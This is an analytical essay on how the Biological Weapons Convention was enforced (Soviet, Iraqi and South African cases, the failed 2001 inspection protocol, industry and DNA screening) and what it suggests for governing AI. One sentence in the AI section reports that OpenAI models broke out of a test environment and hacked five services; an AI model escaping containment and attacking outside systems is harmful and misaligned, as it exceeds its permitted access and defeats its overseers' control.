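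President George H. W. Bush did not mention the Soviet biological weapons programme when he met Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989. The American and British ambassadors delivered a private protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990 (Hoffman 2010, *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*). Leitenberg puts the protest in March, but the Kremlin papers that Hoffman obtained include a letter written in response on 15 May. On 17 May, US Secretary of State James Baker gave the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, a short paper about the programme during a sightseeing trip, while they were in a limousine with only their interpreters. By Leitenberg's count, American and British leaders and officials raised the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991.

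They kept quiet largely because they needed Gorbachev. He was negotiating with them over German reunification and nuclear arms while facing food shortages, independence movements and a challenge from Boris Yeltsin. Hardliners tried to overthrow him in August 1991. A public accusation might have embarrassed him and strengthened the military officials who ran the programme. A formal complaint would have achieved little, because the Soviet Union could have vetoed any Security Council investigation. Moscow could also easily deny a public charge, as it had done for a decade with the American accusations about Sverdlovsk.

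The Kremlin papers show how past lies made it harder to admit the truth. In January 1990 the Soviet foreign ministry proposed telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation, and exchanging some information with the United States. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict every Soviet statement that the country had never had biological weapons. The foreign ministry withdrew the proposal the next day. On 1 August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the US secretary of state, James Baker, "We have no biological weapons." Shevardnadze later wrote that "lying is always unproductive" when he hinted at the episode in his memoirs.

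Leitenberg judges that the private pressure had "no success" in closing the programme, and he is right about Gorbachev's time in office. The pressure did get foreign experts into the country. A joint American and British team visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991 and left more suspicious than it had arrived. Months of negotiation had given its hosts time to clean up. Soviet officials kept the team out of some areas by claiming a quarantine, and at one institute senior officials contradicted their own technical staff, who had admitted to research on smallpox.

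Private pressure achieved more than public accusations had. That does not prove it was the better method, because by 1990 the West also had a first-rate witness and was dealing with a more open Soviet government. Kelly thinks the investigation would have been inconceivable earlier.

### Yeltsin's admission and the three-power visits

Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him about the outbreak. In February 1992, as president of Russia, he told Bush that the American accusations were true. In April he issued a decree promising that Russia would obey the treaty, and in May he said publicly that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. But he let the officials who had run the programme keep their jobs. That summer new defectors reported that the work was continuing, and the United States and Britain protested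 again.

The three governments issued a joint statement in September 1992 that became known as the Trilateral Agreement. Russia agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with limits to protect commercial secrets. The three governments also planned to exchange information about past programmes, cooperate on biological defence and help convert facilities to civilian use. Kelly reports that only the visits to non-military sites went ahead, because negotiators were soon absorbed in arguing over access to the military ones.

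Russia first held an inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute in November 1992. The American and British observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The inquiry concluded that the institute was doing nothing wrong, which frustrated the observers. In October 1993 and January 1994, the visiting teams went to four Russian sites, including one they had seen in 1991. At the three new sites, they found evidence of the old offensive programme, including buildings with space for filling weapons.

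Counting the visits in 1991, the teams saw only seven of the 40 to 50 facilities and never entered a military one. The sample also favoured the outer parts of the programme, since Kelly describes Biopreparat as on its periphery. The visits confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said but could not show that the programme had ended.

Gorbachev's invitation had set no conditions, but Soviet officials soon wanted to inspect Western sites in return. In December 1991 they visited four American sites. They saw remains of the programme Nixon had closed, and claimed the United States was keeping it in reserve. In early 1994 the Russians visited two sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer, an American government laboratory and a company in Liverpool. Pfizer agreed only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks these return visits kept the process going, but also turned attention away from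 Russia and weakened American and British confidence in it.

The talks then failed over military sites and Russia's refusal to give a full account of its past work. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the US secretary of state, Warren Christopher, and got no answer. Kelly blames the collapse partly on a lack of collective resolve. By the mid-1990s the United States and Britain had other disputes with Russia that they were more likely to settle, and an investigation that kept finding problems was a political burden. They had enough evidence to continue but put other interests first.

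### Western money for former weapons scientists

The United States and the European Union paid to dismantle the programme, funding the conversion of Biopreparat and agriculture ministry institutes to civilian work. The International Science and Technology Center in Moscow offered weapons scientists civilian projects so that they would be less tempted to sell their skills to other countries.

This looks like a reward for the largest known violation of the treaty, but the money achieved what the official visits had not. Leitenberg says it opened the civilian institutes to outsiders and provided assurance that their work had become legitimate. He adds that virtually no weapons expertise or material appears to have spread to other countries. Kelly still saw reason to doubt Russia's commitment to ending the secret work, because many directors who had taken part in it were still in charge in 2002.

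The United States could also withhold aid. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) reports that in April 2002 the American government declined to certify that Russia was complying with the BWC. That hampered a Pentagon programme to reduce the threat from Russia's old weapons complex. Threatening to cut this aid could not put much pressure on Russia, because cutting it would also make the United States less safe.

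### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq's experience shows how much outsiders can do when they set the terms of disarmament. Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, after losing the Gulf War, so it was not a full party for most of its programme. The Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire and sent inspectors with far greater powers than the teams in Russia had. Several of the inspectors in Iraq had taken part in the Russian visits, and Kelly says that experience proved invaluable. Iraq denied having an offensive programme until 1995, when inspectors and a high-ranking defector made the denial untenable. The inspectors destroyed its main production plant the following year.

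Iraq suffered enormously under a trade embargo, but its biological weapons were not the original reason for it. The UN Security Council imposed the embargo because Iraq invaded Kuwait, then kept it in place to enforce disarmament. Without the invasion, Iraq might have kept its programme for years, because other governments had done nothing serious to stop it. The embargo is therefore evidence that a defeated state can be made to disarm, rather than that the world reliably punishes cheating.

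The 2003 invasion is an even worse model for enforcement. In 2002 Kelly, who had led many of the inspections in Iraq, thought it only "remotely possible" that Iraq and Russia had ended their programmes. Searches after the invasion showed that he was wrong about Iraq. Iraq had got rid of its programme without giving a full and credible account of it, so complying with the ban did not protect it from invasion.

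South Africa ratified the BWC in 1975 and started a biological weapons programme six years later. Foreign governments imposed sanctions on it in the 1980s because of apartheid, while the programme was still secret. American and British diplomats protested privately about the programme in 1994, shortly before the election that ended white-minority rule. The new government inherited the evidence and investigated in public, but a court acquitted the programme's head, Wouter Basson, of all charges in 2002.

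In both Russia and South Africa, the government that started the violation had been replaced by the time the country had to answer for it. Punishing Yeltsin or Nelson Mandela for their predecessors' weapons would have made little sense and might have discouraged them from admitting what they found. But if exposure usually comes after a change of regime, leaders who decide to cheat can expect to avoid the consequences. Brezhnev, for example, died in 1982, ten years before Russia admitted the violation.

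### Who has used the complaint procedure

No government filed a formal complaint with the Security Council over the Soviet programme. The parties have held only two formal meetings to consult on a suspected violation, and both concerned accusations against the United States. In 1997 Cuba accused it of dropping a crop pest from an aircraft, and the governments that met could not reach a definite conclusion.

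Russia called the second meeting in 2022, a few months after it invaded Ukraine, and claimed that laboratories there were developing biological weapons with American help. The laboratories had received money from an American programme that grew out of the effort to secure the old Soviet weapons complex, and UN officials said they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. When the meeting ended without agreement, Russia made the first complaint to the Security Council in the treaty's history. On 2 November the Council voted on a Russian proposal to set up an investigation. Only Russia and China supported it. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

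The outcome was reasonable, since Russia had not made a convincing case. But a veto could have blocked even a strong case, and Kelly expected Russia to use its veto if anyone proposed an inquiry into its programme. The procedure might still work against a weak state with no protector on the Council.

Russia also faced few consequences when its complaint was rejected. A government can use the procedure to publicise a false accusation, and the parties have no independent inspectors who could quickly refute it. The absence of inspections therefore harms honest governments as well as helping those that cheat.

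### Toxin poisonings and the sanctions of 2026

In the most recent case, British diplomats told the OPCW, the international chemical weapons body, in October 2026 that Russia had "highly likely" used the toxin epibatidine to poison the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in a Russian prison in 2024. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* also accuses Russia of using Novichok, a nerve agent, in England in 2018 and against Navalny in 2020. Russia denies the accusations. Novichok is purely a chemical weapon, but toxins fall under both the chemical and the biological treaty, so Britain could raise Navalny's death with the OPCW, which has inspectors, unlike the biological treaty.

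Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories on 6 July 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). The sanctions covered people Britain linked to the 2018 Novichok attack or to Navalny's death. They are a clearer penalty than anything the Soviet Union faced for its biological programme, because a government publicly named people it held responsible. But they came more than two years after Navalny died, and they probably did little additional harm to the Russian state, which was already under heavy sanctions over its war in Ukraine.

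Earlier penalties do not seem to have deterred Russia. Western governments expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats after the 2018 attack, but Britain says Russia poisoned Navalny in 2020 and again in 2024. The penalties may still have prevented other attacks, but they were evidently too small or too uncertain to stop a government that badly wanted to silence an opponent.

### When cheating pays

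A simple calculation helps explain why the penalties failed. Suppose a government expects to gain 10 from a secret programme after paying for it, with a 0.2 chance of exposure and a penalty of 20 if it is exposed. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 20 = 4, so cheating leaves the government 6 better off on average.

| Change | Gain | Chance of exposure | Penalty | Expected penalty | Does cheating pay? |
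|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | Yes |
| Better detection | 10 | 0.6 | 20 | 12 | No |
| Heavier penalty | 10 | 0.2 | 60 | 12 | No |
| Some of both | 10 | 0.4 | 30 | 12 | No |
| Less useful weapon | 3 | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | No |

If only one number changes, cheating is no longer worthwhile when the chance of exposure rises above 0.5, the penalty rises above 50 or the gain falls below 4. Inspections would mainly raise the chance of exposure. The new network of laboratories to analyse toxins, which Britain supports, would also raise it, though by less, by making a poisoning easier to trace. The last row applies to the many governments that had little use for biological weapons.

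In the table, exposure always leads to the penalty, which was not true of the Soviet Union. Let r be the chance that other governments impose the penalty after exposing the cheating. If q is the chance of exposure and P is the penalty, the expected penalty is q × r × P. If r is 0.25 and P is 20, the expected penalty is only 5 even when exposure is certain, which is less than the gain of 10. To deter this government, other governments would have to be more willing to impose the penalty, even if inspections caught all cheating.

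Exposure can also deter cheating by taking away the gain. Suppose exposure always brings the penalty of 20 and also ends the programme early enough for the government to gain nothing from it. Cheating is then worthwhile only if 10 × (1 − q) is greater than 20 × q, which means the chance of exposure, q, must be below one in three. The threshold was one in two when the government could keep its weapons after being caught. Iraq lost its weapons this way, while the Soviet Union kept its programme for more than a decade after Sverdlovsk.

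False accusations weaken deterrence. Suppose a state gains 10 by cheating but has a 0.5 chance of being exposed and suffering a penalty of 30. Its expected penalty is 15, so cheating isn't worthwhile. If a state that complies also has a 0.2 chance of suffering that penalty, it expects to lose 6 anyway. Cheating then adds only 9 to the expected penalty, which is less than the gain of 10, so it becomes worthwhile. After 2003, a government in Iraq's position could reasonably doubt that giving up its weapons would keep it safe.

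All these numbers are invented, and the leaders of 1971 may never have reasoned this way. But the calculation shows that a violation can go unpunished because of several different failures. Outsiders eventually learned a great deal about the Soviet violation, but they had no practical way to punish it and often had good reasons not to try.

### Whether exposure shrank the Soviet programme

Optimists can reply that other things matter besides punishment. By the late 1990s most of the Soviet programme's civilian institutes had opened to outsiders, converted to other work or run out of money. Pasechnik and later defectors helped to bring this about by exposing the programme, since Western governments would not otherwise have known which institutes to visit or which scientists to support. The treaty also helped, because it made the programme a violation that the United States and Britain, the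 treaty's other two depositaries, had a right to raise.

The timing suggests that exposure alone was not enough to end the Soviet programme. After the Sverdlovsk accident, the Soviet Union moved its production and carried on. After Pasechnik's defection, Gorbachev's government denied everything. The large reductions came only after the Soviet state had collapsed and the programme had become unaffordable. Kelly writes that institutes such as Obolensk turned to civilian work more for economic reasons than because of arms control, and he could not tell how much of the change at other sites was due to the visits.

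The destruction of the Soviet stockpiles is also ambiguous evidence. Soviet leaders were discussing it by November 1986, three years before Pasechnik defected, but Leitenberg thinks they did not start until late 1989. Fear of exposure may have prompted them to act. Even then, they planned to keep the rest of the programme, including the plants that could make new weapons. Destroying the stocks would have removed some of the most incriminating evidence while leaving them able to make more weapons.

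The pessimists are right that the Soviet Union, the largest violator, escaped punishment. But exposure probably made the reductions of the 1990s faster and easier to check, although economic collapse was the more important cause. Exposure had the least effect on the part of the programme that the military kept for itself, where Russia's three main biological laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, according to Leitenberg.

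## What happened when controls would have cost industry money

No company relied on biological weapons for its income, so banning them cost business almost nothing. Checking that states obeyed the ban would have cost business more, because many of the sites inspectors would need to see belonged to drug companies and vaccine makers.

Pessimists expect companies to resist controls that cost them money, and the history of chemical weapons makes that plausible. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, part of the American chemical industry produced poison gas in the First World War and then lobbied successfully against ratifying the Geneva Protocol. The companies had allies in the Army and among veterans, so they were not solely responsible for the outcome. The United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975,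 and by then the industry had stopped making the weapons.

### The inspection protocol of 1995–2001

In the early 1990s, revelations about the Soviet and Iraqi programmes persuaded governments to try to add verification to the BWC. The parties agreed in September 1994 to negotiate a legally binding protocol, and the Ad Hoc Group worked on it in Geneva from 1995.

The United States had blocked such talks in 1991 because it believed that no international body could verify the treaty. Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation for most of the negotiations, writes in *The BWC Protocol* (2004) that the Clinton administration shared this doubt. The administration supported the talks anyway because it thought that more openness about biological work could deter some cheating.

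Under the draft protocol, each government would declare each year the sites on its territory that seemed most open to misuse, such as large vaccine plants and biodefence laboratories. Inspectors would make what the draft called "transparency visits" to randomly chosen declared sites. They could also make a clarification visit if governments could not settle questions about a declaration by talking.

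A government with evidence of cheating could ask for a challenge investigation of a suspect site or an unusual outbreak of disease. An executive council of member states would have to approve the request. In every case the hosts could negotiate over what the inspectors saw, a practice called managed access. A company could keep a room closed, but it would have to make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions another way.

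The *CBW Conventions Bulletin* explained in September 2001 that these measures were meant to make a government less certain that it could hide a forbidden programme. A government that used a declared plant would have to lie about it and risk a visit. Using a secret plant would avoid the visits, but the government might face an investigation if a defector exposed the site.

### What the drug companies feared

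The drug industry opposed only part of the protocol. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, August 2000) presents points on which PhRMA, the main American drug lobby, agreed with the Federation of American Scientists, which wanted strong inspections. Both supported yearly declarations, challenge investigations and managed access. They also agreed that the manager of a private site, rather than the government, should decide what inspectors could see.

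The scientists thought transparency and clarification visits were essential, while the industry thought they would endanger trade secrets and companies' reputations for too little benefit. A note printed with the joint article cites an American bill of November 1999, according to which a single strain of bacteria could represent a large part of a company's investment, and losing one to an inspector could cost billions of dollars. This fear had some basis, because a stolen microbe, unlike a stolen chemical sample, can multiply.

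The industry also argued that the visits would not work. Gillian Woollett of PhRMA told Lisa Seachrist of the trade publication BioWorld that most plants could get rid of the evidence within hours. PhRMA preferred surprise challenge inspections, which would leave a plant less time to clean up. But if a plant can get rid of the evidence within hours, even a surprise inspection could easily come too late.

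The United States held a trial visit at a government-owned site. *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol* (Brown, 2021), a set of Commerce Department slides, reports that the visitors learned only a limited amount of proprietary information. They also became more suspicious of the areas they could not enter, even though their hosts had offered other ways to answer their questions. The trial's organisers concluded that it was "almost impossible" to show that a site was not being used for weapons. Managed access seems to have protected most of the secrets, but it made an innocent site look worse. One trial at a government site is weak evidence of how visits to drug companies would have gone.

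A rough calculation shows why the same visits could look both harmless and useless. Suppose a company owns a strain worth $1 billion, has a 1% chance of a visit each year, and has a 1% chance of losing the strain if inspectors come. Its expected loss is $1 billion × 0.01 × 0.01, or $100,000 a year, which a large company could easily afford. If a weapons plant has the same 1% chance of a visit each year, and inspectors would recognise the work half the time, the chance of catching it over ten years is 1 − 0.995^10, or about 5%.

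More frequent visits would raise both figures. The numbers are invented, but the trade-off was real, and companies had no commercial reason to accept even a small loss. Supporters of the protocol could answer that random visits were meant to deter cheating only together with the declarations and investigations.

### The American rejection

On 30 March 2001 the chairman of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, proposed a compromise text of 218 pages. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support it, even with changes. The negotiations then collapsed, as Whitehair and Brugger reported in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

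Mahley gave five main reasons in his speech, which the State Department published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). All five had some merit, but there were also counterarguments to each.

| Concern | Mahley's argument | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catching cheats | Thousands of American sites could be relevant, perhaps tens of thousands, and inspectors would see very few | Inspections can deter some cheating without covering every site |
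| Biodefence secrets | The United States had the largest programme of any participant that had described one, so it had the most to lose | Managed access would also apply at defence sites |
| Trade secrets | Even a plant's capacity or layout could help a competitor | The drug lobby accepted investigations under managed access |
| Export controls | Some countries wanted to abolish existing limits on sensitive exports | Tóth's text left out most of these demands |
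| Ratification | The text did not meet American constitutional requirements, so the Senate might reject it | The Senate had approved inspections of chemical plants in 1997 |

Mahley's argument about catching cheats was the most important, because it implied that redrafting would not help. He said the United States had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and found that even these would not produce complete or accurate information. Most visits would also be to countries with large biotechnology industries, and those countries were the least likely to be building weapons.

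Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) called the decision "a huge mistake" in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*. Mahley did set a high standard. The 1991 visits to Soviet institutes had not produced complete information either, but they gave the United States and Britain good reason to keep asking questions.

### How much industry mattered

The United States rejected far more than PhRMA, the drug lobby, had asked it to, which is the best evidence that industry did not decide the matter. PhRMA objected to routine visits, which negotiators could have removed. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, the United States instead rejected the whole idea of a legally binding protocol, which shocked many delegates.

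The lobby had also failed to control American policy in the 1990s. Ward describes a long struggle inside the government between officials who wanted a protocol modelled on the chemical weapons treaty and officials who wanted something much smaller. By 2000 the United States supported random visits, despite the industry's opposition.

The wish to protect secret biodefence work was probably a stronger motive for the rejection than the wish to protect trade secrets. In September 2001, a few weeks after the rejection, the *New York Times* revealed secret biodefence projects run by the CIA and the Pentagon. Critics thought some of them came close to violating the BWC. Under the protocol, the government might have had to declare such work or conceal it from inspectors.

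The Office of Technology Assessment found that American negotiators in the chemical weapons talks often emphasised the need to protect trade secrets, although protecting national security information was a much greater problem. Officials may have done the same with the biological protocol, since a company's secrets are easier to defend in public than a spy agency's.

Before George W. Bush took office, officials of both parties already doubted that inspections could catch cheats. The Clinton administration kept negotiating despite its doubts, so they cannot fully explain why the United States walked out in 2001. The Bush administration's distrust of treaties was probably part of the reason. CBS News, in *U.S. Rejects Anti-Germ Warfare Pact*, noted that the United States was already facing European criticism for rejecting initiatives on climate change and the small arms trade. But the administration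 did not reject every treaty, and Mahley's speech endorsed several existing arms control agreements, including the chemical weapons treaty with its inspections.

Ward argues that the negotiations would have failed even without the American decision. Every country had to agree before the text could go forward. Russia wanted the protocol to set how much of each agent a site could hold without suspicion, which could have protected a secret programme. Russia and China opposed investigations of suspicious outbreaks, and Iran said there would be no protocol unless the dispute over export controls was resolved. In May 2001 a group including China, Iran and Pakistan called for a return to the older draft, which was full of unresolved disagreements.

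This account comes from a member of the delegation that many people blamed for the failure. The Acronym Institute reported that about fifty countries, nearly all the participants, wanted to finish the protocol. But diplomats also told the institute they suspected that some of these countries had endorsed Tóth's text to gain political credit, knowing that the United States was about to reject it. The protocol might well have failed later even if the United States had not withdrawn, but we can't know.

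Industry influenced the protocol's content more than its fate. Companies had become warier of inspectors after the badly handled Russian visit to Pfizer in 1994, and they pressed for strong managed access. The resulting limits made inspections less likely to expose a cheat, which gave sceptical officials a better argument for rejecting the protocol. Industry therefore contributed to the failure, but the United States would probably have rejected the protocol in 2001 even with the drug companies' support.

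Some people in the industry thought its fears about inspections were exaggerated. CSIS, a research centre in Washington, worked with more than a dozen senior scientists and managers from drug companies to plan trial inspections (CSIS 2004). Industry experts had earlier disputed the common view that inspectors could not monitor compliance with the BWC without endangering trade or defence secrets.

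### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in January 1993, international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants. The United States had roughly 20,000 chemical manufacturing plants, and American companies worried that foreign inspectors would steal their secrets. Their main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, nevertheless began supporting a ban on chemical weapons in 1978 and helped write the inspection rules.

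The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons for this. American companies no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would not cost them sales. They thought they would get better rules by helping to write them. They also expected that opposing the ban would damage their image, which had already suffered from the use of napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam.

The companies also made proposals of their own, and in one case they wanted broader inspections than the American government did. In 1989, firms with about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity sent representatives to a conference in Canberra. Two years later, the American association and its foreign counterparts asked negotiators to extend random inspections to many more plants. This would spread the burden more evenly across countries and make it harder to hide weapons work in an ordinary factory. The American government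 first supported the proposal, then helped to narrow it because it would have exposed sensitive military sites.

The treaty also made it costly for a country to stay out, because it restricted trade in certain chemicals with non-members. *Industry, business support CWC*, a White House advocacy sheet from 1997, cites the association's estimate that American companies would risk $500 million to $600 million of trade a year if the United States did not join. That was equal to about 1% of the industry's exports, which the association's president put at $60 billion in a letter quoted in *Business backs the CWC*. The share was small, but so was the cost of joining. The White House expected fewer than 2,000 American companies to have any obligations under the treaty and only about 140 to face routine inspections.

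Companies had also tested the rules in seven full trial inspections. Companies could cover sensitive equipment, and the treaty limited how long inspectors could stay. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that inspections might only slightly increase the risk of industrial espionage, because there were so many other ways to steal secrets.

PhRMA and the Biotechnology Industry Organization both opposed routine visits under the BWC, but the White House listed both as supporters of the CWC. They were evidently willing to accept treaty inspections that would fall mainly on other companies. But biology is also harder to inspect. Chemical inspectors can compare the amounts of a substance that a plant makes, uses and ships. According to Brown's slides, a single *E. coli* bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram and can divide every 15 minutes. In ideal conditions, its descendants would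 weigh about a gram after ten hours, so an inspector learns little from knowing how much a laboratory had that morning.

The chemical industry's support for the CWC has lasted. The International Council of Chemical Associations' *ICCA Statement in the Fifth CWC Review Conference* (2023) confirmed the industry's "steadfast and continuing support". This is good evidence against the idea that industry always blocks arms control. It is much weaker evidence that companies will accept limits on a profitable hazard, because the CWC let them go on selling nearly all their products. By contrast, after the First World War, the companies that had made money from poison gas fought the ban on it.

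### Limits on risky pathogen research

Governments have also tried to restrict gain-of-function research on dangerous pathogens. In October 2014 the United States paused new federal funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a case-by-case review, which covered very few projects.

The Biden administration issued a broader policy in 2024, due to take effect in May 2025. Just before it took effect, President Trump signed an executive order that went further. The order stopped federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended it in the United States until a new policy was ready. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal research money for up to five years. The White House was supposed to publish the new policy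 within 120 days but missed that deadline in September 2025.

These measures weaken Nate Soares's 2022 argument that governments could not act against this research even after a pandemic. The American government did act, even though its own laboratories lost grants and its researchers lost time. But it acted mainly by withholding its own money, which is much easier than stopping a company from spending private money, and no large industry lost a product. The restrictions also depended on one government's decisions, with no agreement binding other countries to do the same.

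The delays show how hard it is for officials to define which experiments are dangerous without stopping ordinary work on vaccines and infectious disease, a difficulty that has little to do with profit. Scientists disagree about where to draw the line. Article I of the BWC avoids this problem by judging work by its purpose, but a rule against risky research can't do the same because most of the scientists doing such research have peaceful aims.

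### Screening orders for DNA

DNA screening is a better test of the claim about profit, because companies sell the possible hazard. Researchers routinely order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. Suppliers that screen orders check whether the requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening costs money and can delay a sale.

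In 2009, several leading gene synthesis companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen orders, which no government yet required. The American government published guidance the following year, but it was voluntary, and companies that did not want to screen could stay out of the consortium.

Competition makes that arrangement fragile. Suppose, for illustration, that a supplier makes a $5 profit on a $100 order and screening would cost it $3. If its rivals don't screen, it has to give up more than half its profit or charge more than they do. A legal requirement for everyone to screen would let them all raise their prices, so a responsible supplier might prefer one, much as the chemical companies wanted inspections to cover more of their competitors.

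In 2024 the American government adopted rules that would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, and they missed that deadline as well. In July 2025 his administration's AI Action Plan called for a similar requirement with real enforcement. The European Commission proposed a law in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory in the European Union.

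The slow progress on screening therefore looks more like a failure of governments than a victory for industry. But suppliers that screen can still fill nearly every order, and screening costs them little compared with what they would lose if a government limited how much DNA they could sell.

### The treaty talks since 2022

After 2001 the parties to the BWC went more than twenty years without negotiating on verification. They returned to the subject in December 2022, when the Ninth Review Conference created a working group to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty, including on compliance and verification, according to an American government statement reposted by EIN Presswire as *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*. Ward, who had blamed other countries for the protocol's failure, led the American delegation.

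The review conference had encouraged the group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. CBW Events (2026), which publishes daily reports on the negotiations, describes the frustration of the many delegates who wanted to meet that target and could not. By the end of its August 2026 session, the group had spent 55 working days on the substance of its task.

According to CBW Events, the treaty's small support staff calculated after that session that delegates had provisionally agreed 93.5% of the text. The remaining 6.5% could contain the hardest questions, so success may be further off than that figure suggests. NTI reported progress in August on a system for reviewing new science, but deep disagreement about controls on transferring biological materials and technology. Some countries want easier access for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep the right to refuse exports that might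 help a weapons programme. Ward described much the same dispute in the 1990s, when it had little to do with the drug companies' secrets.

The American proposal for an AI verification system, announced in September 2025, appeared to reverse a long-standing policy. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2025) noted that Washington had opposed verification machinery for more than two decades, though the title suggests a low opinion of the proposal's substance. In October, the United States (2025) told a UN committee that it would strengthen the BWC with "modern tools", and called Trump's speech a "wake-up call". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised the treaty's supporters to spend less effort analysing the details and more on using the political opening.

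The cost to industry would depend on what information the system used. Software that compared government declarations with scientific publications and trade records would cost companies very little, but it would be poor at detecting work that nobody had declared or published. If governments wanted it to analyse production records from private plants, companies would have the same reasons to worry about trade secrets as they did in 2000, and governments the same reasons to protect their biodefence laboratories.

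The working group is due to hold its last session from 7 to 11 December 2026. It works by consensus, so a single government can still block its recommendations, whatever companies think of them. The treaty's members will meet from 14 to 16 December. The Tenth Review Conference should take place in 2027, but as of August the parties had not chosen the dates.

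## How AI compares on the features that mattered

The bioweapons record suggests six questions to ask about AI. How much military value would states give up by controlling it? Do they have another way to do the same job? Can it harm the people who use it? Who earns money from it? Do governments or companies hold it? What would happen to a state that cheated? Other resemblances matter less, including the ability to self-replicate, which worried Bill Joy most. That ability mattered for bioweapons mainly because it made some of them dangerous to their users.

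*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. Critics of that analogy object that AI has uses across the whole economy, is hard to detect and comes largely from private companies. Hatz replies that we still learn something by finding out why a successful policy would not work for AI. That is a good reason to make comparisons, but it doesn't support citing the BWC as proof that AI can be controlled. That argument requires AI to resemble biological weapons on the features that made restraint possible.

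### Military value and substitutes

In 1969 the Joint Chiefs were almost alone in seeing much use for biological weapons. AI has far more support among soldiers and political leaders. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

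Commercial models can also do work that governments pay hackers to do. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Armies can also find out much more easily whether AI works. Commanders could not learn from the Army's trials in the 1960s what a biological agent would do to an enemy population. An army can use AI for supply, intelligence or cyber defence in peacetime and see the results every day. Biological weapons had low military value in large part because armies had little confidence in them, and confidence in AI is likely to grow.

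For countries that had both, nuclear weapons could serve the same strategic purpose as biological weapons. No other technology can do what AI does across so many tasks, so a state that gave up AI would have no substitute.

Military decision-making is one task, though, in which people can substitute for AI. On 20 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping had agreed at a meeting in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that it should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Both countries can accept this easily today because they already have officers who make those decisions.

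Keeping a person in charge may become a worse substitute. Liao supports the rule but warns that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. If AI comes to act much faster than people can, keeping a person in charge will put an army at a disadvantage. The promise would then become harder to keep, as the landmine ban did for Finland and Poland once they feared an invasion.

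Meselson's argument that the United States should not pioneer a cheap weapon for others to copy also applies poorly to AI. Frontier AI is extremely expensive to build, so a rich country has the same reason to stay ahead in it as in nuclear weapons. A finished model is cheap to copy, however, and a government can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded the way it can destroy a stockpile of anthrax. Meselson's reasoning therefore supports keeping the most dangerous models secret better than it supports not building them. Xi has favored openness instead, at least in public. *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (The Daily Jagran, 2026) reports that he urged countries in July to use open-source AI. He later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of countries.

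### Revenue and ownership

Ending the American biological programme saved the government money, whereas stopping AI development would cost its owners a great deal of money, and the amount is growing quickly. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about fourteen times as much as a year earlier, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) gives $33.2 billion for the first nine months, which means the company took in more from July to September than in the previous six months.

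Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). WLRN's total of more than $107 billion includes private sales to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion.

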